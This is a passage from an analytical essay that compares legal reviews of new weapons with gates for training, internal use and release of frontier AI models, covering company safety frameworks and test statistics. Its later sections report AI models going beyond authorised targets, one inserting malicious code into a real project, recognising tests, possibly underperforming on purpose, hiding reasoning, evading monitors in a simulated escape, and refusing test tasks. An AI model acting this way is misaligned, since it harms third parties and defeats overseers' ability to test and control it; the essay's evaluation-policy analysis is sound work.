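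The memorandum does not mention the two approvals, and its general policy could support either keeping or weakening them. Officials could cite its call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" to merge the approvals or grant waivers more readily. But it also calls for rigorous testing and for a directive that respects the chain of command, and sign-off by senior officials arguably serves both. Congress is also working on the subject, and Liang reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

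A rewrite could also keep both approvals but exempt more weapons from them by changing the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks. If a new definition allowed this, the department could treat such a swarm as semi-autonomous and skip both approvals.

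Just Security also finds it unclear how tightly the term limits broader categories, such as any armoured vehicle. The 2023 text is clearer on this point than the criticism suggests, because it states that a general class or type of target is not a specific target group. A new version without this sentence would exempt many more weapons.

### One invented model's path

Suppose a company plans a new frontier model called Heron and must first decide whether to pay for the training run. It knows the run's size and training data, and it has results from smaller experiments and from Heron's predecessor. From these it can forecast fairly well how accurately Heron will predict text, but much less well which dangerous tasks Heron will be able to do. A weapons reviewer at the study stage also lacks test results, but usually knows what the weapon is for. But nobody at the company has decided that Heron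 should be able to help someone make a pathogen, so a reviewer has no specification to reject.

The first American approval relies heavily on plans, which suggests a way around this. The reviewer could ask whether the company is ready for a more dangerous model than it expects, instead of predicting whether Heron will be safe. The company would have to show that it has planned tests during training, that its security would be good enough if Heron crossed the next capability threshold, and that a named person can stop the run. The American timing also fits. Formal development begins after the early design work, and the equivalent point for Heron comes after the small experiments but before the company commits most of the computing power.

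Training corresponds to development, and Germany's phased reviews are a reasonable model for reviewing it. The company would test Heron at intervals, and someone would decide each time whether to continue. Early results can be falsely reassuring because further training and better tools often bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. The company can still change the data, add safety training or stop, but it cannot remove a single dangerous ability as cleanly as an engineer can replace a weapon's fuse.

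The tests can also cause harm. An army fires a new missile on a range, where a miss does limited damage. If testers give Heron software tools and it can find unknown security flaws, it may be able to escape the test environment. The company therefore has to check that environment before the test, so some safeguards must be ready well before anyone considers a release.

When training ends, the company's engineers will want to use Heron to write code and run experiments. This is fielding by the Pentagon's definition, because they are using the model for real work. The stricter second approval therefore belongs before internal use, even if the company plans no release for months. Before release, Heron could introduce errors into software the company relies on for safety, or a thief could copy it. It could also speed up the company's research so much that work on a successor is well advanced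 before the company fully understands Heron. If a framework applies most of its safeguards at deployment, as OpenAI's does for models at its High level, those safeguards would come too late to prevent this.

Internal use also changes the order of the stages. An army usually buys a weapon and then adopts it. An AI company uses its own model before selling it, so it makes the decision that resembles adoption before anyone else acquires the model.

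A bank that buys access to Heron is at the acquisition stage. By analogy with weapons law, it should do its own review, and it has good reason to, because it may connect Heron to payment systems that the developer never tested it with. But few banks could repeat the tests for biological or cyber danger, and they have little incentive to, since most of the potential victims are not their customers. The bank's review can therefore cover its own use of Heron, but it can't replace the developer's review of what Heron might do for everyone else.

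A defence ministry has more expertise and, if its state is a party to the Protocol, a legal duty to review Heron for any use in warfare. American policy adds pressure to do this quickly. The White House memorandum orders agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also calls for contracts or other measures that prevent a supplier from disabling a model the forces depend on, or from materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. Military reviewers would then hear about a material change before it happened, but the same terms could prevent the developer from withdrawing a model after finding a serious fault.

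Public release has no real equivalent among the four stages. The closest is the study of a weapon for export, which others will use, but an exporting state normally knows who the buyer is. If the company offers Heron through its own servers, it can still close accounts or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The gate before publishing weights should therefore be the strictest, because the company cannot add enforceable conditions later. Government testing before release, which is voluntary in the United States, usually happens around this point, too late to affect earlier internal use.

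The company would also need a rule for urgent cases. Armies can justify a fast track by pointing to troops in danger, and a developer might have a similar case if it needed a new model to fix a security flaw. But if the company accepted competition as a reason, every release by a rival would count as an emergency. The American waiver partly addresses this problem because it requires a decision from someone senior to the officials who would normally give approval, and it leaves the legal review in place.

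### Anthropic's pauses of November 2026

Anthropic recently slowed down at three of these points. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As with the first gate for Heron, the decision depended on the company's readiness because there was no model yet to test.

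The delay would probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). The delay's value depends almost entirely on what Anthropic manages to improve in those weeks.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This stops the models at the last gate, and Anthropic itself will judge whether the filters have improved enough to lift the pause.

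The third measure applies to internal use. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work to make models more capable. The wait delays the internal use most likely to speed up the next model, but does not by itself delay other work inside the company. Two weeks is also short for thorough testing. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report and covered only biological risks. The waiting period would become a release gate if a named person had to record a decision at the end of it. Without that requirement, research could begin on the fifteenth day even if the testers had not finished.

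## The standard applied and the possible outcomes

A decision at a gate requires a test, and weapons reviewers take theirs from existing international law. They usually check for a specific ban first, then apply the general rules that cover every weapon, and then work out which uses to restrict.

### Bans, general rules and restrictions

Under the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary law specifically prohibits the weapon. Prohibited weapons include poison, chemical and biological weapons, and expanding bullets. The list differs between countries because a treaty binds only the states that join it. For example, New Zealand checks weapons against the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States has not joined it and regards cluster munitions as legitimate weapons.

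If no ban settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the general rules. A weapon fails if its nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what a force needs to put a soldier out of action. It also fails if it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that forces cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the Protocol requires. Another rule prohibits weapons likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. These rules leave more room for argument than a ban does, because a chemist can establish whether a shell contains a nerve agent, but reviewers may disagree about whether a wound is worse than the military purpose justifies.

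For weapons that no existing rule covers, the ICRC adds a check against the Martens clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Buchan does not think state practice supports a separate test, and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. Belgium's reviewers keep the clause in mind but do not consider it separately. The disagreement matters for AI because a separate test would be an obvious ground for rejecting a weapon that chooses human targets by itself.

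The reviewer must still decide which uses to restrict. Some rules, such as the one against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, depend on the circumstances of an attack. Commanders have to apply these rules on the spot, but a reviewer can ask whether the weapon will make that harder. The ICRC's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces would struggle to use lawfully against a target among civilians. The reviewer should attach conditions to the weapon's use, which then go into the rules of engagement.

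Buchan applies this reasoning to Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. Because that purpose clearly puts people nearby at risk, he would have reviewers warn commanders of the risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. Reviewers should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

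According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Norway's reviewers may also look beyond the law and consider ethical concerns, the manufacturer, and problems that could arise when Norwegian forces fight beside allies with different legal obligations.

### What counts as expected use

All of these questions concern a weapon's normal or expected use, which states describe differently. The United Kingdom considers a weapon's design and intended use, Belgium its normal and foreseeable use, and New Zealand its use in all likely operational environments. A mortar designed for open country but likely to be used in towns might pass more easily under the British wording than under New Zealand's. The ICRC's view is closer to New Zealand's. It holds that legality depends on how forces are expected to use the weapon as well as on its design and purpose, so a ministry cannot avoid a legal problem by stating a narrow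 purpose.

An army can reasonably leave misuse out of a weapon's legal review because other rules deal with it. A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a crime, but the crime has no bearing on whether the rifle is lawful. Commanders and military courts are responsible for preventing and punishing that conduct.

### Approved, approved with conditions, or rejected

The Dutch commission can approve a weapon, approve it subject to conditions, or reject it. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the commission had approved "only very few" weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. They give no figures, but conditions were clearly the usual result. These conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence and bind the entire armed forces.

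Other countries reach similar results in different ways. Sweden's reviewers formally approve a project or decline to, but when a project fails, they encourage the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use. A US reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone but can recommend training or rules of engagement. Belgium's commission used laboratory tests of non-lethal projectiles to recommend guidelines for users, including safe firing distances.

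Germany sets a more demanding test for bringing a weapon into service. There must be "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which forces can use the weapon lawfully, so a single lawful use would not be enough. A similar test would help in reviewing general-purpose AI models, which always have some harmless use.

Incendiary weapons, which injure or destroy by fire, show how a reviewer arrives at a conditional approval. No treaty or customary rule bans them entirely, although one treaty protocol restricts their use. The reviewer then applies the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects people but not buildings or equipment. Buchan therefore sets the condition that an autonomous incendiary weapon may attack only structures and empty vehicles. The ICRC's version of the customary rule is slightly looser. It permits use against people when no less harmful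 weapon could feasibly put them out of action, and it requires particular care to avoid harming civilians.

An autonomous weapon can meet Buchan's condition only if it can tell an empty vehicle from an occupied one, or if a person checks first. Where reviewers doubt that an AI system will behave predictably, he suggests limiting it to defence, to stable surroundings, or to use under constant, direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the system.

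### The thresholds in force

AI companies ask whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if so, whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough. The latest versions of the three main frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, in force since 8 July), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1, from April) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2). Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are broadly similar.

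| Company | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons | Control over changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would need | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
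| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the production of a regulated or new one without human intervention | The company; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No separate level | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates, at least once a year |

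Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help with new weapons, the company recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. In its own plan for the same threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. The company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an earlier commitment to pause, which the company has dropped.

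The policy also has a threshold for AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so two years of progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth.

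Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must explain why they think the benefits justify the risks. A weapons reviewer cannot use benefits to justify approving a banned weapon, such as a poisoned one. Under the rule on unnecessary suffering, the reviewer does weigh harm against military need, but not against commercial or scientific benefits.

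OpenAI's High level covers abilities that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and its Critical level covers abilities that could create unprecedented routes to such harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

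OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for risky actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. These steps amount to a conditional approval for internal use. But according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework did not specify the response to a Critical rating when OpenAI published it. OpenAI set the threshold in advance but decided at least some of the consequences only when a model was close to it.

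Google DeepMind's rules come closer to the three Dutch outcomes. A model below every threshold may proceed. A model that reaches one may proceed if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and otherwise it may not. The safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment, unlike those for models that speed up AI research.

The framework lets the company consider rival products, and it treats the extra risk from a release as "likely low" if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. This is a sensible prediction, since a criminal can use the other model, but it is a much weaker standard for release than weapons law applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a state from acquiring chemical weapons even if a rival has them. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its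 own. Anthropic also allows such comparisons, but if one plays a major role in a decision to release, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

The EU Code of Practice lets a signatory company continue only if it judges the risk acceptable, but the company sets its own test for that within certain limits. In the passage METR reproduces, the company defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and they may also use estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be a level the model has not reached.

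Under the Code, a company must define a tier that the model has not reached, which means describing the next level of danger before the model gets there. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, which GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached for cybersecurity. OpenAI would need a further tier to meet the Code's rule for that model, unless it has defined one in a separate document.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

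Unlike a weapons reviewer, who cannot change the ban on poison, an AI company can change its own thresholds. Anthropic has had five versions of its policy in force since 24 February 2026. The version of 26 May revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to Anthropic (2026). The company publishes a log of changes and usually a marked-up text, so outsiders can see what it changed, but they have no vote on the changes. Google DeepMind names neither the people who review its updates nor the body that accepts the risk of a release, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section "thin".

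States are less constrained than this contrast suggests. They negotiate the treaties, choose which to join, and sometimes adopt their own policy instead of a treaty. The Pentagon decided in 2008 that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, before the limit took effect. That limit was much like a company's capability threshold and just as easy to change. The core bans are harder to escape because they bind many states and no defence ministry can repeal them.

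A company also has good reasons to revise its thresholds, because researchers learn which abilities matter, and a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may measure the wrong thing now. But it might instead revise a threshold because a particular model is about to cross it. A release gate could guard against this by fixing the version of the framework before testing begins and using that version for the decision, so that later changes apply only to the next model. Weapons reviewers get much of this protection automatically, because treaties rarely change during a procurement.

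### Misuse and the weapons test

Excluding misuse causes trouble for only some of the AI thresholds. Two of the four in Anthropic's policy concern models doing work that the company wants done. One covers automated research, and the other covers models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, whether or not anyone instructed them to. A reviewer who considered only normal use would still have to examine both.

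A gate needs a different rule for weapons and cyberattacks. The ICRC excludes misuse because almost any weapon can be misused, and the same reasoning would apply to models if the reviewer asked only whether a criminal could use one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead ask how much more a criminal could do with the model than without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The answers can differ greatly between models, so a reviewer can usefully assess misuse.

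Threat models keep this inquiry manageable, much as a weapon's expected use does in a legal review. Google DeepMind's reviewers may also consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If they find many attempts, the safeguards must be stronger. An army deciding whether to approve a rifle would not normally consider how many rifles criminals had stolen, but it would have to consider theft if one stolen rifle could kill thousands of people.

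### Conditions after the weights are public

Conditional approval carries over well to AI, even if the legal test fits poorly. Companies already apply different conditions to different settings, users and purposes. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges the risk acceptable. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its filters, so they can get answers that the public cannot.

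When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can enforce some conditions more consistently than an army can, because a filter checks every request while an officer cannot watch every soldier. Filters can still fail, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee its safeguards against attackers who keep adapting. But the company can repair a filter or withdraw access when it finds a problem. Conditions therefore work best when they are technical and the company controls them, since a clause in the terms of service depends largely on the customer's cooperation.

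Publishing the weights removes this control, because users may then be able to strip out the safeguards, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. A licence will not stop a terrorist either. For a dangerous ability, the reviewer's only useful options are then to approve or reject the release. The company could instead publish a less capable model, much as a Dutch service can propose an alternative weapon.

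Weapons law prohibits weapons whose effects a force cannot limit, and this rule is fairly close to what a reviewer would need for publishing model weights. If a model could give novices serious help with a biological weapon, publishing its weights would create a similar problem, because nobody could restrict that help to legitimate researchers. By analogy, a reviewer should reject publication even if most users would be harmless. If a model lacks such abilities, losing control over who uses it matters much less, and the reviewer could approve publication without conditions.

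Google DeepMind's framework does not go that far. It recommends strong security for the weights of models that reach its critical levels, but allows an exception if the company itself judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Theft of the weights raises the same difficulty as publishing them, so a conditional approval also depends on whether the company can keep them secure.

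### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that rival companies agree on limits, which would take some of the standard out of each company's sole control. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, made the wider case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if they could not understand it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods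 and human abilities improved.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two or three equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under a limit, companies could not go below a set value without further safeguards.

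The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that testers can calculate after pretraining, before the company trains the model further or deploys it. It could therefore be used at an early gate, where tests of dangerous abilities are least informative.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the scales are not comparable and a score of 0.8 at one might correspond to a quite different ability at another.

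His other objection, which is harder to address, is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". A limit based on perplexity alone would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equal, since both have a loss of about 0.904. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 improved after pretraining.

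The 400-gram limit in the St Petersburg Declaration was a simple number too, but any party could weigh a projectile and get the same answer. AI companies could come closer to that by testing on a common set of unpublished text, which would answer Kaplan's first objection. To answer the second, they would also need to test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could run both kinds of test without passing one company's code to another.

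## The evidence reviewers rely on

Weapons reviewers are often lawyers, and much of what they know about a weapon comes from the people who want to make, sell or use it. A review's value therefore depends on how well the reviewer can check that information. The national rules that Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded in 2017 give reviewers quite different powers to check it.

### What weapons reviewers receive and can demand

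Germany asks for the fullest file. Its review group normally receives a complete technical description of the weapon, including its intended use, actual effects, reliability, and any risks that remain when forces use it as intended. The file also covers effects on the natural environment and, where relevant, includes medical opinions on the weapon's effects on the human body. The group can ask for more information or another expert's assessment at any time.

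Sweden's reviewers work from documents supplied by the agency that requests the review, which must make sure the relevant tests were done. The reviewers can ask for more if they think the results fall short of scientific standards or are hard to interpret. They include medical and weapons experts, so they can probably spot a badly run test, but they would find it harder to notice from the documents that the most important test was never run.

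In Belgium, the head of the weapons programme must give the review commission whatever it needs to decide, and the commission always asks for the manufacturer's technical description. It may also run its own tests, if necessary and possible, or use results from other states. A technical description would hardly have been enough to set safe firing distances for non-lethal projectiles. The commission drew on work by the Royal Military Academy, which fired at stand-ins for the human body and built numerical models of the impact.

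The Dutch commission bases its trust in a manufacturer's data partly on its past experience with the company. At a minimum, it checks the data against public sources. If it cannot do a specialist test itself, it can ask the service seeking the weapon to do it, commission a scientific institute, or have the producer test to the commission's own requirements. It never treats a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful as sufficient. It gives more weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government will share its reasons or has a good record in such reviews.

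Having the producer run tests the commission specifies is a sensible compromise for a small office. The producer has the equipment and staff but cannot choose an easy test. The commission still depends on the producer to report every result.

Elsewhere, reviewers' access to evidence depends more on the case. The British defence ministry may run independent tests to verify a manufacturer's information, and the experts it consults must confirm the facts in the legal advice before the lawyers sign it. Switzerland runs its own tests if necessary. New Zealand leaves most testing to the team developing or acquiring the weapon. US policy generally does not specify what a reviewing lawyer must consider, although reviews of non-lethal weapons require data on their effects on people. But the lawyer can draw on a large testing system, because each military department must have an independent agency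 that tests equipment under realistic conditions.

Dutch reviewers do not usually examine a weapon's reliability, because procurement officials already do. This division of work is reasonable for a rifle that might jam, but less so for software that selects targets, because the software's error rate helps determine whether forces can tell combatants from civilians.

### Four difficulties with AI systems

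Buchan gives four reasons why a reviewer may struggle to judge an AI system even with good technical advice. One is opacity, because developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Without an explanation, he thinks a system's excellent record of telling combatants from civilians could be "more luck than judgement". Luck seems unlikely if the record is long, since chance alone would rarely produce thousands of correct answers. A more likely problem is that the system relies on something peculiar to the test range, such as the clothes the actors wore.

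He is also concerned that training data may be incomplete, artificial or biased, which can make the system behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Some systems keep learning in use and may develop new behaviour after the reviewer has seen the test results. Finally, an enemy might hack the system and reprogram it to target civilians, or alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Ordinary tests are poor evidence that a system can withstand such attacks, because attackers look for rare cases that the testers missed.

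Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If a release gate applied this standard strictly, probably no frontier model would pass, because nobody can yet fully explain how one works. A workable gate would have to accept extensive testing and restrictions in place of a full explanation.

In his example, an armed driverless vehicle is accurate at low speed on stable ground in good weather but much less accurate at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these test results into a checklist of restrictions for commanders.

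The checklist can cover only the conditions that were tested. Even two speeds, two types of ground and two types of weather make eight combinations, and the example gives results for two. A commander who wants to drive slowly over rough ground in good weather has no result to go on. A cautious reviewer would allow only the combination that passed, until somebody tested the others.

A reviewer of a frontier model cannot list its conditions of use as easily as a weapons reviewer can. The model may work in dozens of languages, on almost any subject, for minutes or days, with whatever tools a customer connects to it, so testers can only sample these conditions.

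### Who tests a frontier model

Most of the evidence for a release comes from the developer, which chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes the system card. This resembles the Swedish arrangement, except that in the United States no reviewer has a general power to reject the tests as unscientific and ask for more.

The tests are extensive. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI used separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels of biological ability. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tested conduct, including whether the model deceived users when its search tool was broken and whether it took a planted opportunity to cheat on hard hacking problems. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work that its staff give to Codex, its coding agent.

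The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known government tester. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, including their cyber, chemical and biological abilities. It also tests how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the tasks. When a model refuses a task, the tester gets no evidence of how it would have done the work.

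The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its role in particular releases is harder to establish. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. OpenAI calls this disclosure a preview, and it may not have involved any government testing. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

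SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so thirty days would be generous by comparison. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time with models before release than they used to, while the cost of the computing power they need has soared.

Short tests are especially likely to miss behaviour that appears only in long tasks. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its Mythos Preview model work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test thoroughly in a day.

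Outside testers of AI are also in a weaker position than the Belgian commission. Once an army has a batch of projectiles, it can fire them at any target it chooses. A tester of an unreleased model depends on the developer for access, time, versions with the safeguards removed, and internal evidence that the developer may withhold. The Dutch approach might help a government that lacks the computing power for its own tests. The government could specify the tests, have the developer run them, and send an observer to check that the results are complete.

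### When the test itself does harm

AISI had its own accident in the summer of 2026. In cyber tests, it gave models the internet access a real attacker would have and switched off the filters against misuse. It then reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the assigned task in 10 of them. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that, in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

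The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes seem necessary, but restricting internet access makes a test less like a real attack and may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

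### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never fails. They can't conclude that its failure rate is zero, but they can work out how high the rate could plausibly be. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

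(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 trials about 5% of the time, so passing them all does not prove that the failure rate is lower. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would produce 10,000 failures a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. The limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so testers would need 30 million such trials to lower it to one failure a day at the same level of use.

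The severity of each failure also matters. One successful attack on a power grid could do far more harm than ten thousand wrong answers about train times. For rare and severe harms, a reviewer needs either an enormous number of trials or some other reason for confidence, such as a safeguard outside the model.

The same arithmetic applies to a result OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but a result of 0% in 100 independent trials would still allow a failure rate of about 3%, while 0% in 3,000 trials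 would allow about 0.1%. A gate should therefore require the number of trials as well as the percentage.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may tell them little more than 100 trials would. No number of error-free trials on a dry, level road can establish a limit on the armed vehicle's error rate in a storm. Criminals widen this gap between testing and use for AI models, because they search for the requests most likely to get past the safeguards and then repeat them.

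### When the model recognises the test

The limit also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The 3,000 trials then measure only its behaviour during testing, and the rate in real use could be almost anything.

A reviewer can calculate how much partial recognition weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 100, or 100,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. More generally, if the model recognises a share *r* of *n* tests, the limit is about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). As *r* approaches 1, the limit becomes too high to be useful, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

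GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the system card as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its results on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's, but similar results are weaker evidence if the model recognised more of the tests. Mowshowitz therefore takes this to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. He also predicts that future versions will always know when they are being tested. The finding makes that plausible but doesn't establish it, and a model may show signs of awareness without behaving differently because of it.

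Recognition could also distort tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for the High level of biological ability and made a small net gain on the tests for the Critical level. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed, though he offers no direct evidence. A model that did this could stay below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards that the threshold triggers. Weapons reviewers have to worry that a manufacturer might hide a fault, but not that a shell might deliberately underperform in a test.

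A reviewer cannot easily measure *r*, because testers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), based on tests of models before release, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

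凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could presumably also work out that it is being tested without writing that down. A transcript with no such remark is therefore only weak evidence that the model believed the task was real.

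The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often they conceal anything in ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a further experiment on monitors, which are often AI systems that review another model's actions, its written reasoning or both. The researchers told models to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models escaped undetected more often than earlier ones, although the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The study also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, and that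 kind of difference invalidates the failure-rate limit. The paper still treats monitors as a core way of stopping an agent before it causes harm.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examined whether Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project because it assumed that nobody in the test was real. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A reviewer who only questioned the model would have formed far too favourable a view of how it would act.

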